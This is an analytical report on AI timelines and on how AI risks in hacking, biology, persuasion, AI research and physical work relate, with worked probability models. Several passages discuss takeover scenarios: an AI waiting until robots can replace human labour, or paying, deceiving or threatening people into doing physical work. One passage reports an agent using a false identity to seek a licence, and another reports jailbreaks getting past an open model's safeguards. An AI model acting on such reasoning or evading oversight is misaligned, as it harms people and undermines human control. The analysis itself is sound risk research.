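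Erdil and Barnett largely agreed about how uneven AI progress is but disagreed about its consequences. Erdil's median date for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away.

Barnett and Erdil both thought that AI would transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, and that brilliant scientific research would be a small part of it. They also thought that AI was lagging at ordinary tasks. Barnett complained that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing system, went round in circles on simple pages. Erdil pointed out that Claude had taken about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, although it had surely read many guides to the game.

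Erdil thought the hard part that remained for AI was carrying out plans and adapting them when circumstances changed. AI had gone from hopeless to excellent in mathematics within five years, but he saw no comparable trend in this ability. Barnett agreed that such skills were difficult but expected AI to acquire them much sooner than Erdil did.

A small difference in the assumed rate can produce a gap this large. Suppose that practical competence has to double ten times before growth reaches 5%. That takes 10 years if it doubles every year, and 35 if it doubles every three and a half years. Two forecasters could agree exactly about mathematics, programming and today's robots and still give dates 25 years apart, because the date depends on the slowest necessary ability.

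Barnett also asked whether Erdil's forecasts kept moving in the same direction. If every revision brings the date forward, a forecaster should expect the next one to do the same, and might as well make that revision now. Erdil had recently shortened his median forecast for AI that could do any remote job from about 40 years to 30. He replied that he had not revised his views often enough to show a bias.

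Events since then favour Barnett on at least one point. Erdil thought revenue was a better guide than test scores because it reflects whether AI does useful work. In 2023 he expected leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time of the podcast, he expected this in 2028 or 2029. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026. Much of the demand came from AI agents that could finish long programming projects, which takes some of the practical competence Erdil had found missing. But programming is unusually easy to check, and higher revenue from it is little evidence of progress in robotics. The capabilities Erdil considered hard may therefore arrive at different times, with agents that work on computers coming well before machines that can work in a kitchen.

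### Jobs, growth and human hands

Petersson describes his shop and café as having no human "decision-makers", but people still make the coffee. This reverses a common picture of automation, in which machines take over manual work and people keep making the decisions. If AI learns to manage and do office work before robots become dexterous, displaced office workers will compete for physical jobs and may push down wages there. If robots then learn those jobs too, workers will have few other jobs to move to. Governments could reduce the loss of income through taxes and benefits, and they would have more time to act than a network defender has to repair a flaw.

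Robots could also speed up industrial growth, because if they could build more robots and factories, a shortage of workers would no longer limit it. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. Barnett saw only a 70–80% chance of growth above 30%, even if cheap AI matched people at everything. Growth that fast could end a great deal of poverty, but pollution and weapons production could grow just as fast.

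Capable robots would become widely available some time after the first one was built. Stanford HAI reports that AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has made about 10,000 humanoid robots. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 17 years to pass a billion. Factories are hard to hide, so people would have some warning. People would have less warning if a software update could make millions of existing robots more capable overnight.

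The point at which AI no longer needs people for physical work matters for AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain lasting control against people's wishes. AI now depends on people to run power stations, mine metals, make chips and replace broken parts. An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so one with the goal of staying in operation would have a strong reason to wait until machines could do all this work. Until then, people also have some power over AI because they can refuse to do the work.

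Some takeover scenarios do not require robots, because an AI system could get people to do the physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Mona has already hired staff and used a false identity to seek a licence, though on a tiny scale and with Andon Labs watching. A system that controlled a government or a large company could leave most employees in their jobs, and many of them might not know who was giving the orders. The system could then have robots built to replace them.

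An AI system might also cause a catastrophe that it would not survive. It could pursue a goal that did not depend on its own future, or overestimate how long its data centres would run without people. A forecast of when robots will replace human workers therefore helps date one kind of takeover, but other catastrophes could happen sooner.

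## Whether the risks are independent

Hacking, biological weapons, persuasion, AI research and physical work differ in almost everything that someone preparing for them would need to know.

| Ability | First strong demonstration | Who can cause harm | What else harm requires | Can people undo it? | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | April 2026, a whole attack on a simulated company network | Criminals, states, AI agents acting alone | A target with an unrepaired flaw | Partly, but stolen data stays stolen | Fast repairs, early access for defenders |
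| Biological weapons | April 2025 on a written virology test, none for a beginner's practical work | States, trained scientists, perhaps beginners | Intent, materials, a laboratory, skilled hands | No | Model safeguards, screening of DNA orders |
| Persuasion | 2025–26, against champion debaters in written conversation | Campaigns, states, companies that run chatbots | People's attention | Opinions drift back, but election results last for years | Usage rules and fact-checking, both weak |
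| AI research | 2026 for coding and specified experiments, none for setting the direction | AI developers, AI systems that escape control | Chips, time for experiments | Perhaps not, if people lose control | Monitoring of AI agents, agreed slowdowns |
| Physical work and business | By early 2026 for taxis and warehouse picking, none for general housework or profitable management | Employers, governments, AI systems that escape control | Many robots, and factories to build them | Lost income yes, a takeover no | Taxes and benefits, people's power to refuse work |

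Harm follows some capabilities sooner than others, in large part because attackers need different things besides AI. The defences outside the AI model differ just as much. The similarities are mostly in the models and the companies behind them. A few developers build nearly all the leading systems, and AI acting against its operators' wishes is a danger in three of the five rows. Several of the capabilities have also improved over the same years. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and they began to outperform people with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work.

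### Three meanings of independence

People who call two AI risks independent may mean any of three things.

- The dates are independent: learning when AI crosses one threshold does not change the forecast for another.
- The harms are independent: once both abilities exist, learning that one has caused a disaster does not change the chance that the other will.
- The defences are independent: learning that one defence has failed does not change the chance that another will hold.

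Independence between the dates is the least plausible kind of independence, because better general training improves many abilities at once. Biological design tools come closest to an exception because they depend on specialised data.

Harms can be independent even if the dates when the capabilities arrive are not. A ransomware gang wants money and a doomsday cult wants deaths, so one group's success may not necessarily help the other. But a state at war might use both hacking and biological weapons in the same month, and so might an AI system that had escaped its operators.

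A model's safeguards against different misuses may well fail together, but defences outside the model can fail separately. For example, a failed software patch is no evidence about whether a vaccine will work. How independent the risks are therefore depends on how much of the protection comes from the models rather than from outside defences.

### What dependence does to the numbers

The figures here are invented to show how dependence works, and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that an AI-assisted cyberattack, an AI-assisted epidemic and a loss of control over an AI system each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster within some period. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

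1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

If the three disasters always occur together, because a single event triggers them all, the chance of at least one is only 5%. If at most one can occur, perhaps because the first would lead the world to shut down AI development, the chance is 15%.

Now suppose there is an equal chance that society is prepared or unprepared. Each disaster has a 1% chance if society is prepared and a 9% chance if it is unprepared, so the average is still 5%. The chance of at least one becomes

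½ × (1 − 0.99³) + ½ × (1 − 0.91³) = 13.8%.

That is only slightly below 14.3%, so a forecaster estimating the chance of at least one disaster can almost ignore the common cause. But the common cause raises the chance of two or more disasters from 0.7% to 1.2% and nearly triples the chance of all three.

A rarer but more powerful common cause raises the chance of multiple disasters much more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leading model leaks without its safeguards, and that each disaster has a 41% chance if it leaks and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each disaster's overall chance is again 5%, but the chance of two or more is now 3.7%, about five times as high as if they were independent.

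| How three 5% risks are related | At least one | Two or more | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They exclude one another | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Society prepared or unprepared | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| A rare leak | 10.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| They always occur together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 15%, because the three columns sum to the expected number of disasters, which is 3 × 5% however the risks are related. If dependence lowers the first column, it therefore raises the total of the other two by the same amount.

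That matters mainly because two disasters could be far more than twice as bad as one. An epidemic kills more people if hackers have disabled the hospitals' computers, and countries that might have sent help may need it themselves. If a single disaster does 1 unit of damage and two or more together do 20, the expected damage is 0.28 units when the risks are independent, 0.36 when society may be unprepared, and 0.81 in the example with the leak. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would badly underestimate the expected damage, even if they got the chance of a disaster roughly right.

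A common cause also affects what people should conclude from a first disaster. In the example with an unprepared society, a catastrophic cyberattack raises the probability that society is unprepared from 50% to 90%. The chance of an epidemic then rises from 5% to 8.2%, even though the attack did nothing to cause one. A forecaster who already knew that society was unprepared would have put the chance at 9% before the attack and would leave it there afterwards. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the risks are independent because one of them knows more about the common cause.

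### One model, many abilities

The most obvious common cause of these risks is the general AI model, which can write an exploit, explain an experiment and argue about politics. Anyone who removes its safeguards may get all of these capabilities at once. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions cyber and biological capabilities together when it warns that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models.

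In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so this comparison needs outside confirmation. Some exists for a different open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it helped with exploits and offensive operations without pushback.

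These tests covered hacking, so they don't establish how well the same models' safeguards would work for biology. With a closed model, the developer can also run a separate filter for each subject, which makes the defences less dependent on each other because a trick that defeats one filter may not defeat the others. Separate filters don't help with an open model, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

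### How quickly open models catch up

Releasing an open-weight model can erase the gap between the dates when two dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose closed models cross one dangerous threshold in January and another in May, and in October a company releases an open-weight model that crosses both. Criminals who rely on open models then get both capabilities on the same day, even though the developers of the closed models got them four months apart.

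How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI measures the lag on its general capability index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, adds an estimate for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 small tasks and on simulated networks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different general index.

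| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Some of the differences come from the methods. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the test scores. It gets six months if it requires the open model's best estimate to be higher. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

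Raschka's figure depends on the day he measured it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model appeared in between. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a forecaster worried only about American releases would expect a longer lag.

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag had grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. None of the estimates covers biological weapons or persuasion, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

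A lag also gives only a rough date for reaching a particular threshold. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking on 1 September 2026. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests that an open model could reach that level between January and April 2027. But AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps of spring 2026. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 did repeat one, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, so the lag on the hardest tasks can be longer than the average.

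Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Releasing an open model is also permanent, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or ban a user.

Theft could spread several abilities too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. This is one forecaster's opinion, based on how common industrial espionage is. A state that stole a model would get all its abilities at once, with almost no lag, but would have good reason not to share it. Open release comes later but reaches far more people.

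### What the first dangerous open release did

By autumn 2026 there was some evidence about what happens when a dangerous ability spreads. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

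"Black October" followed, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks. Lambert still thinks open models speed up existing trouble more than they create a new kind of disaster, but he is nervous and no longer sure "fine" is the right word. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. To use one, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

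His argument is reasonable for hacking, where harm happens often enough to measure. It doesn't extend to biology, where disasters are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that an open model is safe.

Open release also spreads defensive capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The same release could therefore make a technology company safer and a hospital less safe, and the average effect on risk would not describe either.

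### The same people respond

Many of the same organisations deal with all of these dangers. AISI studies hacking and persuasion, and tests models' abilities in biology and autonomous work. This lets it notice patterns across subjects, but if it lost its funding or developers stopped giving it early access, all its tests would suffer at once. Small government agencies may not be able to interpret the evidence fast enough, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra. Cotra wants AI companies to report more to the public so that the warning does not depend on a few officials.

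A gap in the rules can also affect several dangers at once. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, did not cover open models. If an open model with dangerous abilities in both hacking and biology were released, the framework would review neither ability.

Social conditions can make a society more likely to be unprepared. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list conditions that could lead to human extinction through AI, including unsafe races between developers, people losing their economic role, and damage to public discussion of AI's dangers. A race is the clearest common cause, because a company in a hurry is likely to shorten all of its safety tests. The other two conditions connect the five abilities more directly, since AI that replaces workers could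 make people less able to resist a takeover, and persuasive AI could make it harder for voters to agree that any danger exists.

The people who respond to different disasters overlap less. Network engineers repair software, doctors treat patients and election officials count votes, so a shortage of one profession doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of the others. But they compete for money and the attention of the same ministers, which matters most if two disasters happen within months of each other.

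### When one arrival changes another's risk

A common cause raises or lowers several risks together. Risks can also interact, when the arrival of one ability changes how dangerous the next will be. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that knowing the order in which abilities arrive could guide people's plans at least as much as knowing the date of AGI.

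It compares three possible paths. In the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and superintelligence arrives in a world with much the same institutions as today. Forethought calls this a "silent intelligence explosion". In the second, AI agents first speed up the economy. People learn to manage them by trial and error, but many workers lose their jobs and wealth becomes more concentrated. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate.

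Each path calls for different preparation. If the explosion will be silent, Forethought thinks it is especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to arrange a coordinated slowdown. If the economy changes first, it matters more to have laws for managing AI agents and to limit the power of whoever gets rich. If AI improves decision-making first, people could prepare for international agreements that would be too ambitious now.

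Lizka, one of the article's three authors, argued in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that much planning wrongly assumes advanced AI will arrive in an otherwise normal world. A plan made for that world could be nearly worthless if governments had already changed or the public had become much more willing to act.

Forethought considers two arguments for planning around the silent path anyway. The first is that progress may be too fast for earlier AI to change much, and the second is that people working on safety now may have unusual influence if nobody else is paying attention. It replies that technologies rarely improve in huge jumps, that AI already seemed close to causing large changes, and that people are in practice poorly placed to help on the silent path. The events of 2026 support part of this reply, since autonomous hacking, a wave of vulnerabilities and new arguments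 over open models all came before anyone had fully automated AI research. But these changes do not rule out a later explosion that moves too fast for institutions to use what they have learned.

### Help that arrives first

Capabilities could interact for the better if useful ones arrive early enough to reduce later dangers. Critch and Krueger suggest that safe AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Forethought imagines strategic forecasting becoming as routine as weather forecasting. Cotra wants to use early transformative AI to solve the problems that later systems will bring. All three ideas depend on AI becoming good at helping before it becomes too dangerous to rely on, which is not guaranteed.

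Even if the help arrives first, it may not reach everyone. A participant in the forum discussion worried that a government with authoritarian tendencies could get strategic AI before the public does and use it to make its power permanent, without lying. The public might never learn that the technology existed. Lizka agreed that it matters who gets access first as well as what the technology does.

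Another participant saw a possible advantage for defenders, because checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than inventing one that does. Widely available AI could therefore help people notice such plans, but only if the plans are visible and people know what to look for. AI that helps people cooperate has a similar weakness, because it could help a small group collude against everyone else. The outsiders would have a strong reason to stop the group, but would first have to foresee the collusion and organise.

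### After an early disaster

An early disaster could make a later one less likely or more likely. As an invented example, if two disasters each have a 5% chance of happening and are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the first disaster leads to regulation that cuts the risk of the second to 2%, the chance of both falls to 0.1%. If the first instead exhausts the people who would respond to the second, and the risk of the second rises to 15%, the chance of both is 0.75%.

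There are small signs of both effects. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. After Black October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cyber responders were strained. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. It also suggests that there may be little spare capacity if a second crisis comes before the first is over.

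Regulation that addresses one danger well can still miss the next. A law written after a cyberattack might require faster software repairs and do nothing about orders for synthetic DNA. A law requiring outside tests before any powerful model is released would cover more dangers. It would also make the defences against different dangers less independent, since a flaw in the tests could let several through, but it may still lower every risk.

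### Changing the order

Forethought thinks people can influence which changes come first by investing more in some technologies or speeding up their adoption. It argues for concentrating on early changes because they are easier to predict than later ones, and because only people alive before a change can prepare for it, while later dangers will have more people and more AI working on them. It accepts that some later dangers also need early preparation.

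The dependence between abilities limits how far a company can change their order. If the training that improves forecasting also improves hacking, a company cannot easily develop one sooner without the other. Changing the order is more realistic when the abilities depend on different data or tools, or when the aim is to change who uses an ability first.

Anthropic tried the latter with Claude Mythos Preview, giving the model to trusted defenders before the public. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable tool in GLM-5.3. The head start lasted about five months. Its benefit depends on how many of the vulnerabilities maintainers had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3.

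## Forecasting with several arrival dates

When a forecast covers several abilities, its date depends on whether the forecaster means the first ability to arrive or the last. The two dates can be far apart even if every ability has the same odds of arriving by any given year.

### First and last arrivals

Suppose three abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If their dates are independent, the chance that none arrives by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance of at least one is 87.5%. The chance of all three is also 12.5%. If the abilities can only arrive together, the chance of at least one and the chance of all three are both 50%.

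For any number of independent abilities with chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Real abilities probably fall between the two extremes because they share causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each ability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

| How the three dates are related | At least one by 2030 | All three by 2030 |
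| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Fast or slow progress affects all three | 74% | 26% |
| Fully dependent | 50% | 50% |

The same effect appears in dates. Suppose each of the three abilities has a constant chance per year of arriving, with a median wait of four years, and the dates are independent. The median wait for the first is 16 months, because there are three chances each year instead of one, and the median wait for the last is just over nine years. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly answer "16 months", "four years" or "nine years" when asked how far off transformative AI is.

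### What current forecasts predict

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Sarma and colleagues note that some of the site's definitions require skill with robots, which may explain part of the four-year gap.

A stricter definition of AGI can make its forecast arrival decades later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about how to grade AGI forecasts, compares three groups of forecasters, including a Forecasting Research Institute panel. The institute asked its panel when AI would outperform top professionals across non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person, and the median expert answered 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI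 is more likely than not would be later.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, goes to the other extreme and predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own predictions each year, and it counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee points out that nobody can grade the AGI prediction the same way until somebody decides what would count as AGI.

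The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, instead forecasts separate milestones.

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

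*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The method can be done by hand. The AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's median estimates with the forecast. They were that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

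Two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took their agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Three months later, the group changed its forecasts drastically.

The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

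All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their various methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement deserves some suspicion. The methods that agreed in August failed to predict what happened in November, and most of the newer methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff reported, so a mistake in either could affect several of them. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report to avoid helping competitors.

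Other forecasters are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. In July, before the METR report, Wiblin called fully automated AI research "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam rejects the fast forecasts. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that it can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little if any Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures, while the AI Futures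 Project relies heavily on Anthropic. Part of the disagreement could therefore reflect a real difference between companies, or between research code and other work.

| Event | Forecast | Forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
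| "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 |

Differing definitions explain only part of the range in forecast dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's event is fairly close to top-expert-dominating AI, yet the dates forecast for the two are more than 20 years apart. Past accuracy favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the generalists with the best records on world events, were among the furthest off. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. But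 accuracy over 18 months is limited evidence about when AI will manage the last and hardest tasks.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its date forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. OpenAI has already paused some of its training after accidents, so AI could arrive later than the group expects even if it is right about the technology.

Forecasts for different milestones need not move together either. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong copy of the April post, expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did but top-expert-dominating AI later. Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean by a timeline, including large effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if most of these events came years later or never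 happened.

### Multiplying ten steps

The best-known forecast based on the last arrival comes from an Open Philanthropy essay contest. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work on a large scale, at human cost or less. It estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

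| Step | Chance by 2043 |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
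| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate depends heavily on their definition of transformative AGI. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not meet it, and neither would a superhuman system that was too expensive for ordinary jobs. They also distinguish between two kinds of catastrophe. AI might do ordinary work on such a scale that people lose their place in the world, or it might perform a single exceptional feat, such as designing a deadly virus. Cost and versatility matter little for a single feat, so most of the ten steps are unnecessary for it. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of dangerous AI by 2043.

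The obvious objection to this method, which its proponents raise themselves, is that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. To reach 50%, every step would need a chance of about 93%. A low result can still be correct, since a project that really needs ten uncertain things will probably fail. But the forecast will be too low if AI could succeed by a route that skips some steps, or if the forecaster overlooks that success at one step makes success at others more likely.

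Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think they avoided both mistakes. They kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and they adjusted the later estimates for a world in which AI is succeeding. In that world, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster, but they also expect governments to regulate more and war to become more likely.

However, asking only whether each step happens by 2043 leaves out when it happens. If people had the algorithms by 2028, industry would have 15 years to build the robots and power stations, and a war that delayed everything by five years might not matter. If the algorithms came in 2042, even a short delay would push the remaining steps past 2043. A better version would give each step a range of dates and make the later dates depend on the earlier ones. It could easily give a higher probability, because finishing the first steps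 early leaves more time for the rest.

The 16% estimate for the cost step already looks too low. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI completed METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. The analysis covers only tasks that AI can do, so it does not show that AI able to do everything would be cheap. Raising the estimate to 80% would make the final probability 2%, and also doubling the chance that AI learns faster than people would make it 4%. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to a mistake about one or two steps, but not to underestimating the steps in general.

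### A risk model with three dates

The model below uses invented numbers to show how a risk estimate changes when it includes several arrival dates. Three abilities arrive in years 0, 3 and 8, and each brings a hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Defences improve after each arrival, so each hazard rate halves every two years.

| Ability | Arrival | Starting hazard rate |
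| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Year 0 | 2% a year |
| B | Year 3 | 1% a year |
| C | Year 8 | 4% a year |

Let aₖ be the year in which ability k arrives and hₖ its starting hazard rate. In any later year t, the hazard rate is

hₖ × 2^(−(t − aₖ)/2).

Before year aₖ it is zero. Adding up the hazard from arrival to year t gives

Hₖ(t) = hₖ × (2 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−(t − aₖ)/2)),

where 2 / ln 2 is about 2.885. The chance of at least one disaster by year t is then

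R(t) = 1 − e^(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)).

The exponential is needed because adding the hazards would double-count futures in which abilities A and B each cause a disaster.

In the long run, the last bracket in the formula for Hₖ approaches 1. The accumulated hazard is therefore 2.885 × (2% + 1% + 4%) = 0.202, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.202), or 18.3%.

By year 5, ability A has been available for five years and has added 0.0475 to the cumulative hazard. Ability B has been available for two years and has added 0.0144. Ability C has not arrived. The sum is 0.0619, which gives a risk of 6.0%.

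A forecaster who used one date would apply the whole 7% starting rate from that date.

| Model | By year 5 | By year 8 | By year 10 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three dates | 6.0% | 7.5% | 13.1% | 18.3% |
| Everything arrives in year 0 | 15.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Everything arrives in year 8 | 0% | 0% | 9.6% | 18.3% |

The long-run risk is the same in every row because dates in this model affect only when the danger comes. A single date is therefore enough for estimating the total, but people also have to decide when to hire staff, repair software and pass laws. Anyone who waited for "AGI" in year 8 would begin after about two-fifths of the total risk had passed. Expecting everything in year 0 could also lead someone to spend the whole budget on the wrong dangers and have nothing left for ability C, which poses the worst one.

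The total depends much more on how fast defences improve. The long-run risk would be 9.6% if the hazard rates halved every year and 33.2% if they halved every four years. If the rates never fell, a disaster would eventually be almost certain. An accurate date for each ability therefore does little to help forecast the risk unless it is also known how long the defence will take.

### What a delay achieves

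Now suppose that each extra year of preparation before an ability arrives cuts its starting hazard rate by 10%. A delay can help only with abilities that have not yet arrived, so after one year's delay the accumulated hazard becomes

2.885 × (rates of abilities already here + 0.9 × rates of the rest).

| When the one-year delay begins | Long-run risk, counted from year 0 |
| --- | --- |
| No delay | 18.3% |
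| Before any ability has arrived | 16.6% |
| After A has arrived | 17.1% |
| After A and B have arrived | 17.3% |
| After all three have arrived | 18.3% |

A delay that begins after ability A has arrived lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.7. A forecaster with a single date in year 8 would expect the full 1.7. One with a single date in year 0 would conclude that a delay was no longer worthwhile, although it would still provide most of the benefit because the most dangerous ability had not yet arrived.

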